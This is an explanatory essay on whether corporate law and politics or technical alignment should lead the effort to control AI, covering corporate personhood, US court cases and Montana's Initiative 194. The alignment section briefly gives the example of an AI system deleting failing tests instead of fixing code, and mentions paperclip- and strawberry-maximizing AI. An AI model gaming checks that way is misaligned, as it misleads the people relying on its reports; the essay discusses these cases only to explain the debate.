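# Law and politics or technical alignment: what the fight over corporate harm teaches about AI

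## Corporations as legal persons, and why they are compared with AI

A business corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from its owners and employees. It can outlive its founders, and it acts through staff who mostly had no say in its goals. Since at least the 1950s, a few scientists and writers have noticed that much the same could be said of a machine that makes decisions, and have compared companies with artificial intelligence (AI).

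The comparison has since become part of a policy dispute. On the law-first view, societies should deal with harm from AI mainly as they deal with harm from companies, through lawsuits, regulation and limits on political power. On the technical-first view, such outside controls cannot work on very capable AI unless engineers first learn to build systems that do what people intend. Much of the argument depends on what kind of thing a company is and how well the law has controlled companies.

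### What a company is in law

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Every human being is one (a natural person), and so is a company (a juristic person). A company can therefore own a factory, sign a lease, borrow money, and sue or be sued, all in its own name. If all the shareholders sell their shares, the lease and the debts stay with the company. Lawyers call this corporate personhood, though the phrase also covers later and far more disputed decisions in which American courts extended some constitutional rights to companies.

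Legal personhood for companies exists because big projects need a lot of money. Joel Bakan, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, starts his critical history *The Corporation* with the partnership, which could draw capital only from the few people able to run a business together. The joint-stock company, which emerged in the sixteenth century, let strangers pool their savings and leave the running of the firm to managers. After the South Sea Company collapsed in 1720, the English Parliament outlawed most companies, and the ban lasted until 1825. The capital raised by English railways then grew from £200,000 in 1825 to £230 million by 1849. Shareholders were now so many and so scattered that none of them could direct the firm, so the law treated the company itself as the owner of the track and the one responsible for the debts.

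Ordinary savers still had a reason to avoid buying shares. Shareholders were personally liable for all of a company's debts, so a family with a small stake in a failed railway could lose its house. Limited liability removed this danger by limiting shareholders' losses to what they had invested. Someone who buys $100 worth of shares can lose only $100, even if the company fails owing millions. England adopted the rule in 1856, and the American states followed over the rest of the century. One member of Parliament objected that it offered traders "a limited chance of loss, but with an unlimited chance of gain". The objection is still relevant because a bankrupt company's unpaid creditors may include people it has injured.

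American states had also limited each company to a narrow purpose, a set time and particular places. In the 1890s New Jersey and Delaware dropped those conditions to attract business, and other states copied them. By Bakan's figures, 1,800 companies merged into 157 between 1898 and 1904.

Much of the case against companies also rests on the idea of an externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who did not agree to bear it. The pro-business economist Milton Friedman explains it in the film discussed below as the effect of a transaction between two parties on a third, according to a description carried by New Atlas. In 2008 and 2009, for example, a pipeline operated by Shell's Nigerian subsidiary leaked oil into the creeks around Bodo, a fishing town in the Niger Delta. Fishing families who had no part in Shell's oil sales lost their catch, and the price of the oil did not reflect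 that loss. The townspeople sued in London, and in 2015, more than six years after the first spill, the subsidiary settled for £55 million, which put some of the cost back on the business that had caused it.

Robert Monks, an American investment manager, thinks we should expect such cases. He told Bakan, in a remark that Corporate Watch (2004) reprinted, that the corporation is "an externalizing machine". He means that a firm exists to make money and makes more of it by leaving costs with others than by paying them, not that its managers are cruel.

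### *The Corporation* and its diagnosis

That thought became famous through *The Corporation* (2003), a Canadian documentary directed by Mark Achbar and Jennifer Abbott. Bakan helped write the film while he worked on his book of the same name. The film came out soon after the fraud at the energy company Enron, when American politicians were blaming corporate scandals on a few "bad apples". It opens with a montage of people using that phrase, according to *The Corporation as Person and Psychopath* (Stibbe, 2013), a study of the film's rhetoric. The narrator then asks whether there isn't a better metaphor.

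Bakan himself blames the institution. In his account, a company has built-in imperatives that steer whoever works there, and company law sets the chief one, which is that directors must put the shareholders' financial interests first. His example is Tom Kline, a vice president at the drug company Pfizer, who narrowly escaped a mugging near the firm's old Brooklyn plant in the early 1980s. Instead of closing the plant as planned, Kline set about repairing the neighbourhood, with a security system for the subway station, a school and new housing. Bakan accepts that Kline was sincere. But he reads the law as allowing Pfizer to pay for such things only to benefit itself, and he concludes that corporate social responsibility is "illegal—at least when it is genuine". Legal scholars dispute this reading, which relies on a 1919 ruling against Henry Ford. The university teaching notes *Ideas from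 the film* contrast it with the view of Lynn Stout, who denied that directors have a duty to put shareholders' financial interests first.

The filmmakers then take the law at its word. If a company is a person, what sort of person is it? They go through a series of case studies of corporate harm and tick off traits on a checklist as they go:

- callous unconcern for other people's feelings
- inability to keep up lasting relationships
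- reckless disregard for others' safety
- repeated lying for profit
- inability to feel guilt
- failure to obey the law

About forty minutes in, the psychologist Robert Hare, who devised a well-known test for psychopathy, delivers the verdict that the company is a psychopath. (Accounts differ on whose list it is. Stibbe credits Hare, while others trace it to the American psychiatric manual, the DSM.)

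Hare later took much of this back. In *Snakes in Suits* (2006), written with Paul Babiak, he said the producers had told him that "psychopath" was a metaphor for the worst companies, but that the finished film applied it to companies in general. He argued that this was like studying the most dangerous criminals and concluding that every criminal is a psychopath. Of a random set of companies, he wrote, "some might apply for the diagnosis of psychopathy, but most would not". His remarks on camera were less careful. He said, for instance, that companies would shift blame onto others "almost routinely". Still, his objection is sound as far as it goes, because the filmmakers picked companies that displayed the trait, and such a selection can't show how common the trait is.

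It does less damage to Bakan's argument, which never depended on a sample. He holds that every publicly traded company has the same legal mandate, including those that behave well, and that good conduct lasts only while it is profitable. If he is right about the law, the worry would remain even if most companies passed Hare's test in an ordinary year. But the checklist can't make up for a mistake about the law.

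The film ends with scenes of resistance to corporate power and an appeal to viewers to act. Several reviewers found this remedy insubstantial. Two of them, quoted by Stibbe, pointed out that society puts psychopaths in asylums and asked whether the filmmakers had the same cure in mind for companies. Bakan is more specific in the Transnational Institute interview *Charming Psycopaths* (2020). He would keep the company as a tool for raising capital, and compares it to a lawn mower, which is very good at cutting lawns but shouldn't be used to cut hair. He thinks the restraint has to come from outside, from laws and regulators who answer to voters.

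In the same interview he rejects the alternative of giving companies better goals. Some reformers favour benefit corporations, which sign up to social and environmental standards; others would write such aims into company law. Bakan opposes both. He expects the financial goal to win whenever it conflicts with the social ones. He also objects that unelected managers would decide how much good is enough, and that companies would cite their official good intentions as a reason to do away with regulation, a strategy that is the subject of his and Abbott's sequel, *The New Corporation* (2020).

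Bakan's argument about companies, applied to AI systems, gives most of the law-first view, which holds that people should not rely on a system's having good aims, because outside rules are what protect them.

### What alignment means

Much AI safety research is about technical alignment, which means methods that act on an AI system itself so that it does what people intend. A system can follow its instructions, or score well on whatever its makers measured, without doing what anyone wanted. For example, an AI system told to make a set of failing software tests pass might delete the tests instead of fixing the code. Alignment research tries to prevent this by changing the system, whereas fines and lawsuits act on the people and firms around it. This definition of alignment leaves open whose intentions count. An AI system that carries out its owner's plan to shift harm onto strangers is aligned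 in this narrow sense, even though a lawyer could still object to much of what it does.

### From Wiener's machines to "slow AIs"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised both concerns on neighbouring pages of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954 edition). He warned against letting machines decide human conduct before people have examined how the machines act and know that they will act on acceptable principles. He thought a simple machine could go wrong by following its instructions literally, and a learning machine by making decisions its makers would not have made or even accepted. He illustrated the first danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive it as compensation from the firm whose machinery has just killed their son.

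Wiener then extended the warning to organisations. He wrote that an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is still a machine, and that it hardly matters that its parts are alive. He counted government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations among these "machines of flesh and blood", and he thought that people who hand a decision to one of them evade responsibility as much as if they had handed it to a computer. This is a moral point about the people who delegate the decision. Wiener offers no theory of how companies behave, and he does not say whether the same safeguards would suit both organisations and computers.

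In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that large companies literally meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent. The textbook defines an agent, roughly, as anything that can be regarded as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through some kind of limb or output. Large companies have goals, make plans, keep knowledge in databases and in the heads of their staff, and reach conclusions through set business procedures. A large company is also a separate agent from its boss. Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which could not have happened if Apple and Jobs were the same agent.

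The textbook definition is a low bar, and a thermostat clears it. What gives the argument its force is the list of ways in which these particular agents differ from human beings. A company has no fixed lifespan, so its wealth can compound for as long as it survives. It can split, merge, or set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible for what. Kuipers doubts that it can be conscious, and without the capacity for shame or guilt it has no conscience for social pressure to work on. It can also spend money to influence the laws that are supposed to govern it. (Robots taking over the world struck him, in 2012, as a very small risk by comparison.)

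Kuipers nonetheless thinks Bakan's diagnosis is too strong. He accepts that many companies may well behave like psychopaths, but says they don't have to, because directors may lawfully consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so as good for shareholders in the long run. He tentatively suggests that companies should find ways to draw on the moral sense of the people inside them instead of subordinating it to profit. This is close to the reform from within that Bakan rejects. It also shows a weakness in the comparison with AI, because an AI system has no people inside it who can refuse an order or go to the police, as a company's employees can. Kuipers himself imagined a company, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. His remedy would not work for such a company, because it would have no people whose moral sense it could draw on.

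In 2017 two science-fiction writers, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, brought the idea to a wider public, and Stross called companies "slow AIs". Companies act slowly, through meetings, memos and contracts, yet the people of Bodo still waited more than six years for their settlement. Software can act much faster. That difference may undermine the comparison, or it may only make it more urgent to get rules in place early. This is part of a larger question. If companies are artificial agents with aims of their own, does the way societies have tried to restrain them show how to restrain AI?

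## What the dispute over corporate personhood has shown

Corporate personhood gives victims somebody to sue, and courts have often given companies rights for reasons that have little to do with it. Many American activists nevertheless blame personhood for making companies so hard to restrain. They argue that judges gave companies constitutional rights that belong to human beings, and that companies have used those rights ever since to defeat laws aimed at them. If they are right, the lesson is that no other artificial agent should ever become a legal person. In November 2026 the voters of Montana tried something narrower, leaving companies as legal persons but withholding the power to spend money on elections.

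### How American companies gained constitutional rights

The Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868 mainly to protect people freed from slavery, forbids states to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. California let individuals deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their land but did not let railroads do the same. The Southern Pacific Railroad withheld its taxes, arguing that it was a person and that California had treated it unequally.

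The company won *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) because state assessors had counted the fences along its track as part of the railway, although California law left fences to the counties. The Supreme Court threw out the assessment for that reason, so it did not need to decide whether a company was a person under the Fourteenth Amendment. But the published report opens with a headnote, a summary that the court reporter writes and that has no legal force. The reporter, Bancroft Davis, wrote in it that Chief Justice Morrison Waite had told the lawyers not to argue the question because all the justices already agreed that the amendment covered companies. Davis had asked Waite whether to include the remark. Waite left the decision to him and noted that the Court had avoided the constitutional question.

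Two years later, Justice Stephen Field put the same rule into an actual opinion, in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*. He wrote that there was "no doubt" that the word "person" included a private corporation, although the mining company lost the case. Companies often used the rule. According to a count cited by the legal historian Adam Winkler in *We the Corporations* (2018), the Supreme Court heard 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases about companies between 1868 and 1912, and 28 about the rights of African Americans.

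*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) concerned free speech. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on demand to cable viewers during the 2008 primaries. Federal law prohibited companies and unions from using their own funds for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down that ban and the wider ban on corporate spending for or against candidates.

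Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that the First Amendment protects political speech whoever the speaker is, and that a company is an association of citizens. He did not argue that a company is a person. He added that spending a candidate does not control gives the candidate no reason to return a favour. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that companies cannot vote, and that limited liability and perpetual life let them build fortunes that reflect no public support for their ideas. The decision left in place the federal ban on companies giving money directly to candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld the rules on disclosing who pays for political advertising.

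In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) the right came from an ordinary statute. The Green family owned all of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees. Federal rules required the company's health plan to cover contraception, and the Greens objected on religious grounds to four of the twenty approved methods. They relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which limits the government's power to burden a "person's" exercise of religion. Another federal statute defines "person" to include corporations unless the context shows otherwise. The Court ruled for the company, again by five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the purpose of giving a company rights is to protect the human beings who own it, run it or work for it.

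The word "person" mattered a good deal in *Hobby Lobby*, where Congress had used it in the statute, but hardly at all in *Citizens United*. Congress could also reverse *Hobby Lobby* by amending that statute, whereas only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can reverse *Citizens United*.

### The case for abolition, and its difficulties

The modern campaign against corporate personhood owes much to the Program on Corporations, Law and Democracy (POCLAD), a small group that Richard Grossman and Ward Morehouse founded in 1994. The year before, Grossman and Frank Adams had argued in a pamphlet that Americans had forgotten what a corporate charter was. Early state legislatures granted charters one at a time and could revoke them. Grossman thought that campaigners who fought one permit or chemical spill after another were wasting their effort, because even when they won, the company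 kept its powers and rights.

POCLAD helped start Move to Amend, a coalition that wants a constitutional amendment limiting constitutional rights to human beings. It also wants to end the doctrine that spending money is a form of speech. Its objections to corporate rights extend well beyond elections. In 1978 an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm, Barlow's, used the Fourth Amendment to turn away a safety inspector who had no warrant. In 1996 dairy manufacturers used the First Amendment to block a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. In both cases a legislature had acted to protect the public, and businesses defeated or weakened the measure by claiming a constitutional right.

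These cases are good evidence that constitutional rights help companies resist regulation. They are weaker evidence that personhood is the root of the problem, partly because Winkler found that courts often based companies' rights on those of their members. In 1809 the Bank of the United States wanted to sue Georgia officials in federal court, which only citizens of different states could do. Chief Justice John Marshall allowed the suit because the bank's members were citizens, without calling the bank itself a citizen. Field reasoned similarly at an earlier stage of the California railway litigation, when he wrote that courts would look past the company's name to the individuals behind it.

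Judges sometimes used the idea that a company is a separate person to limit its rights. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), Chief Justice Roger Taney refused to give a bank the constitutional privileges of its shareholders. He argued that if the shareholders wanted to be treated as individuals doing business together, they would also have to pay the bank's debts as individuals. Winkler applies this reasoning to *Hobby Lobby*. On a strict view of corporate personhood, the chain was a separate person from its owners, the Green family, and had no religion of its own. The Court instead let the company claim the family's religious beliefs, even though the family was not personally liable for the company's debts.

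This history weakens the abolitionists' diagnosis more than their remedy. An amendment that denied constitutional rights to all artificial entities would overturn *Citizens United* whatever the reasoning behind it. But it would also take rights away from organisations that many abolitionists admire. In 1956 Alabama demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which was a corporation, and two years later the Supreme Court let the NAACP refuse on behalf of its members. Newspaper companies also rely on the First Amendment.

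Corporate personhood, in its ordinary legal sense, also helps people whom companies injure. When the people of Bodo sued over the oil spills in their creeks, they could sue Shell's Nigerian subsidiary, a single defendant with its own assets. Without corporate personhood, they would have had to find the employees or shareholders responsible and prove a case against each. Move to Amend does not propose to end companies' capacity to be sued, so this counts against the slogan that companies should not be persons but not against the group's amendment. The spills also show how much harm a company can do without relying on rights under the American Constitution.

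### Whether the law makes companies pursue profit

Abolitionists and the film *The Corporation* share a second claim, that company law compels directors to put profit first. The most famous authority for this doctrine, known as shareholder primacy, is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although the company had a surplus of about $112 million. He wanted to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and build an enormous new plant, and he spoke publicly of spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and made cars themselves, sued for dividends. The court ordered the company to pay about $19 million and declared that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

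The judges did not, however, stop Ford from building the plant or cutting his prices, remarking that they were not business experts. Courts now express the same reluctance through the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted in the company's interest if they had no conflict of interest and informed themselves properly. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), for example, a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs complained that the team was losing money because its president, Philip Wrigley, would not install lights for night games. Wrigley reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case, and itself suggested a business reason for his decision, that a declining neighbourhood might be bad for the team.

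Lynn Stout, a law professor whose view of directors' duties contrasts with Bakan's, argued in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008) that the case was about a controlling shareholder who mistreated a minority, and that the sentence about profit was an aside. She also noted that the courts of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, had hardly cited the case in thirty years. A passage in *Hobby Lobby* later helped her side. Alito wrote that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else", and pointed to companies that support charities or exceed environmental rules at some cost to themselves.

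The Delaware cases give Stout's argument less support. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the state's supreme court held that once directors decide to sell a company, they must seek the best price for its shareholders. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) concerned Craigslist, whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a free community service. They adopted a defensive measure against eBay, which owned 28 per cent, to protect that culture after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler struck the measure down. He held that people who choose a for-profit company cannot openly reject the aim of making it valuable for its shareholders. But he did not order Craigslist to start charging for its advertisements.

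A more recent case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dealt directly with externalities. James McRitchie, who owned shares in Meta as part of a broad portfolio, argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its products did to the rest of the economy, and so to his other investments. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the claim in 2024, ruling that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that one company. A shareholder therefore cannot use this duty to make the company consider its external costs, even when he bears part of them.

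In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, drew the pessimistic conclusion that directors have wide discretion over how to run a company but must ultimately use that discretion for the shareholders. *Hobby Lobby* does little to change this, because Alito was a federal judge describing state law and Hobby Lobby had no outside shareholders to object to what the Greens did.

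Bakan's claim that genuine corporate social responsibility is illegal is therefore overstated, but partly right. Tom Kline, the Pfizer executive who repaired the neighbourhood around his plant, would have been safe in court, because a director can almost always describe such spending as good for the company. Courts, at least in Delaware, are much more likely to punish a director who announces that shareholders' returns do not matter.

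Pressure for profit also comes from outside the courts. Investors can vote directors out or sell to a hostile bidder, and executives often receive much of their pay in shares. In a survey of 401 financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, about 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. No court requires such cuts, and they may harm shareholders in the long run. Rewriting directors' legal duties would leave most of this pressure in place, which supports Bakan's doubts about giving companies better official goals.

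### Montana's Initiative 194

Montana has fought over corporate money for more than a century. Mining magnates known as the Copper Kings had bribed state legislators, and the Amalgamated Copper company dominated the state's politics. In 1912, 76 per cent of voters approved a Corrupt Practices Act that barred companies from spending to influence elections, according to *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The US Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2012 because it conflicted with *Citizens United*.

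Jeff Mangan, who had spent six years overseeing the state's elections as its commissioner of political practices, looked for another way. He founded a volunteer group, the Transparent Election Initiative, and took up an idea from Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute in Washington. Because a company has only the powers that a state grants it, Moore proposed that a state stop granting the power to spend on elections. He told Osmonbekov that this would redefine companies rather than regulate them.

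Mangan's group also drafted constitutional versions. Under one, which FindLaw reproduces, Montana would have revoked every company's existing powers and granted back an approved set at the same time. Another, CI-135, which the Montana Supreme Court (2026) considered, would have written a similar limit into the state constitution. The version that reached the voters, Initiative 194, was an ordinary statute, which the group filed on 8 January 2026, according to Ballotpedia. Furshong (2026) reported in *Montanans push back against corporate money* that Mangan announced in June that volunteers had collected at least 20,000 more signatures than they needed.

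The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* gives the statute's definition of an "artificial person" as any entity that owes its existence, legal status or limited liability to Montana law. The term covers nonprofits, partnerships and trade associations as well as business companies. It also covers companies from outside Montana that do business or own property in the state. A company with no other connection to Montana counts as doing business there if it pays for election spending in the state.

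Montana law has long given such entities whatever powers are "necessary or convenient" to their lawful purposes. Initiative 194 keeps that phrase but excludes "political spending power", the legal capacity to pay money or anything else of value to support or oppose a candidate, party, political committee or ballot measure. Human beings can still spend unlimited amounts of their own money. Registered political committees can spend too, and news organisations not controlled by a party, candidate or political committee can publish news and editorials.

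If a Montana mining company spent $50,000 to defeat a ballot measure, the spending would be legally void and the company would forfeit the privileges Montana had granted it, including limited liability and perpetual existence. Its shareholders could face personal claims for its debts. To regain the privileges, the company would have to surrender the full $50,000, promise to comply and meet any further conditions the state set. The penalty is weaker against companies chartered elsewhere, because the drafters did not change privileges granted by other states. A Delaware company would keep its Delaware limited liability, and Montana's attorney general would have to rely on court orders and repayment.

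Supporters hoped mainly to close a route for anonymous donations. A rich donor can give money to a nonprofit, which passes it to a political committee. The committee then reports only the nonprofit's name. Under Initiative 194, the nonprofit could no longer pass the money on. The donor could still give directly to the committee, but the committee would report the donor's name. Move to Amend supported the measure but warned that billionaires might spend more and that companies would keep their other constitutional rights.

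Voters approved the Montana Plan on 3 November 2026 by 65 per cent to 34, with almost all the votes counted, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). Opponents sued in federal court that evening, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, and the state Republican Party's central committee. They argue that the statute violates the freedoms of speech, assembly and the press, and that it is too vague to show which actions it forbids. The party says it depends on contributions from companies and other entities to pay for its independent campaigning. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes.

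On 16 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, refused to defend I-194, saying it infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*). Mangan's group then asked the court to let it defend the measure instead (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

Moore's best argument is that no court has ruled on whether a state must give companies the capacity to spend on politics. The history of corporate charters supports his argument. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court treated a charter as a contract that a state could not rewrite at will, and states responded by reserving the right to amend the charters they granted. Initiative 194 relies on this reserved authority and leaves every shareholder and employee free to speak and spend as an individual.

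Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, told Osmonbekov that a state cannot escape the First Amendment by calling speech a power. "The Supreme Court isn't engaged in a semantic game," he said. Smith accepts that states can make rules for companies, but he denies that they can make companies give up constitutional protections in exchange for the benefits of incorporation. Kennedy's opinion in *Citizens United* supports him, because it rejects such an exchange even for advantages like limited liability. Moore can reply that a company gives up nothing if it never had the capacity. Justice William Rehnquist made a similar argument in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), where the Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in ballot campaigns. In a dissent that no other justice joined, he argued that a state which creates companies need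 not give them a political voice.

Moore's reasoning would also allow much more than its supporters want. If a state may withhold the capacity to spend on elections, it could perhaps withhold the capacity to publish criticism of the governor, and a newspaper company would have no more claim to publish that criticism than a mining company has to spend on elections. The drafters exempted news, but on their theory the exemption is a favour from the state. Montana also did not create the Delaware companies whose spending it wants to stop. Finally, judges often look through a company to its members, so they can treat the statute as a limit on people who have joined together to speak.

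Under current precedent, the challengers have the stronger case against most of the statute. The ban on direct gifts to candidates is more likely to survive, since *Citizens United* did not protect such gifts, and the drafters included a clause that keeps the valid parts in force if a court strikes down the rest. The Supreme Court could also reconsider *Citizens United*. CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*, a brief from an anti-corruption group, argues that the safeguards the justices were counting on in 2010 have failed. That is a reason to overrule the decision, but the aim of Moore's plan is to make overruling it unnecessary.

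Hawaii may provide the first answer. Its governor signed a similar law, Act 11, in May 2026, to take effect in July 2027. A local think tank and the US Chamber of Commerce have each sued. Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, reported in mid-November that both requests to block the law were before the same judge.

### A bundle of powers, protections and duties

Moore and his opponents agree that companies can own property, be held liable for their debts and appear in court, but disagree about one power. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1926 that in law "person" signifies "what law makes it signify". Calling something a legal person therefore settles very little until somebody specifies which rights and duties it has.

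American companies hold theirs from several different sources:

| Part of corporate personhood | What it means in practice | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Property and contracts | The company owns the factory and signs the lease | Mainly state legislatures |
| Liability to lawsuits and prosecution | Victims can claim against the company's own assets | State legislatures and Congress |
| Limited liability | Shareholders need not pay the company's debts | State legislatures |
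| Religious exemptions under the 1993 Act | A company such as Hobby Lobby can refuse some federal duties | Congress |
| Equal protection and free speech | The company can challenge a statute as unconstitutional | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| Privilege against self-incrimination | Companies do not have it and must hand over incriminating records | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
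| Spending on elections | The company can pay for political advertising | In dispute: Montana and Hawaii say the states can |

A legislature could create a legal person that can pay damages but cannot fund a campaign, or one whose owners remain liable for the harm it does. Anyone who proposes legal personhood for AI systems has the same choice about which rights and duties to include. It would be a mistake to reject every form of AI personhood because *Citizens United* was wrong, or to assume that an entity that can be sued must also have a right to speak.

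The parts of legal personhood are easier to separate on paper than in practice. Judges, not legislatures, gave companies equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. The companies already had property to defend and the money to hire good lawyers, and they then used this protection against legislatures. Lawmakers who design a new kind of legal person can list its powers, but they cannot be sure that courts won't add others. A power is also much easier to withhold at the start than to take back. Montana's voters first barred companies from spending on elections in 1912, and they are now back in court over the issue.

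## The case for putting law and politics first

Companies build nearly all the AI systems that people use. Several writers therefore want to start from the long effort to control companies, and they treat the training of well-behaved AI systems as a smaller matter. None of them sets out the whole case, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. Companies are artificial agents with aims of their own.
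2. Societies have restrained companies mainly through outside rules, and hardly at all by improving their character.
3. Companies build and direct AI systems, so a system that obeys its maker serves the maker's aims.
4. Whether an AI system does harm depends largely on how people use it.
5. Outside rules therefore deserve priority over work on the AI systems themselves.

Steps 1 to 4 are claims of fact, although the claim that companies are agents also depends on how loosely one defines an agent. Step 5 is a judgement about priorities. It depends on two further assumptions: that legislatures will pass good rules and that such rules will work on very capable AI. Some of the people who make the argument doubt these assumptions.

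### What has restrained companies

In the summer of 2017 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation. He had earlier given the example of an AI system with the job of picking strawberries, which might end up covering the whole world in strawberry fields. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, replied that Musk had described a technology start-up, which also chases growth and ignores the damage. (Scott Alexander objected, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), that the worry about AI did not come from Silicon Valley.)

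Chiang thinks the imagined strawberry picker lacks insight, by which he means the ability to ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He thinks companies lack it too. Their managers presumably have insight as individuals, but the market does not reward them for using it, which is why people look to governments for oversight. He complained in 2017 that the internet had almost no oversight. Some technologists were proposing to make future AI "friendly", with goals that match human ones. Chiang found this ironic, because society had done nothing to match Facebook's or Amazon's goals to the public good. He suspected that friendly AI was "simply more fun to think about" than regulating an industry.

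That may explain why engineers neglect regulation, but it is not evidence that regulation works. Chiang offers little evidence that it does. He ends by asking companies to rethink their own behaviour, the kind of reform from within that Bakan rejects.

Charles Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to computer hackers in Leipzig that same month, compared companies to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything that people need to live. Stross said that a company must make money to survive, so it will pursue money whatever its purpose, such as selling beer or insurance. He called regulators the "tool of choice" for keeping such machines in check, and gave the example of cars. In the 1930s brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra, and in the 1950s cars did not come with seat belts as standard.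 Regulators changed this without making carmakers any less interested in profit. Some firms did move first, such as Volvo, which began fitting three-point seat belts in 1959, years before the American government required seat belts.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers, garment manufacturers and early aviation companies competed by cutting corners on safety, because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. They argue that this competition ended in each industry once regulation made the companies bear that cost. They see something similar in self-driving cars. Cruise put cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind.

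By contrast, regulators have been slow to act on social media, and Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason is that its harms are hard to trace. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car failed, but nobody can easily show that a recommendation algorithm was to blame when a teenager becomes depressed after years of scrolling. Outside rules seem to work best where somebody can trace the harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media.

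Stross described two more ways for regulation to fail. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules or their enforcement. His example was Ajit Pai, who then headed the American telecoms regulator and had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. The other is delay, as with the European Union's rule on cookie notices, which arrived in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people online. Stross expected delay to be an even bigger problem with AI that changes faster than lawmakers can act. He therefore accepts most of the history in the law-first argument but doubts that the same remedy will be enough for AI.

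### Whose aims an AI system serves

A company already has humans "in the loop", since its executives and directors can overrule what it does. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computing books, argues that this oversight often fails because companies pay them partly in stock options, so they profit from the conduct they are supposed to restrain. He cites Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, which lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings they were planning for doctors. He expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that own them.

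Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, saw a similar conflict at Facebook while representing Frances Haugen, who leaked the company's internal documents in 2021. He told John Battelle in *Why Can’t We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?* (2024) that the documents showed engineers working hard to make the platform safer, for instance by limiting the spread of misinformation, and managers repeatedly vetoing their recommendations. On this account, the engineers knew what to do but lacked the authority to do it, and better alignment methods would not have given them that authority. If a company wants an AI system to keep people on its app for as long as possible, a perfectly aligned system will do that very well.

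This is a good argument that technical alignment is not enough, but it does not show that alignment matters less than law. A regulator who fines a company for what its AI system does relies on the company to change the system's behaviour, and the company can do that only if its engineers know how.

### Why safety depends on use

Engineers may be unable to prevent some harms by changing a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for the newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email may resemble an ordinary note about an urgent deadline from a colleague or a marketing department. The danger comes from the web page behind the link, which the model never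 receives. To reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails, engineers would have to stop it from writing any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that engineers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, depending on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on models useless, so the two sides disagree more about the slogan than about the principle.

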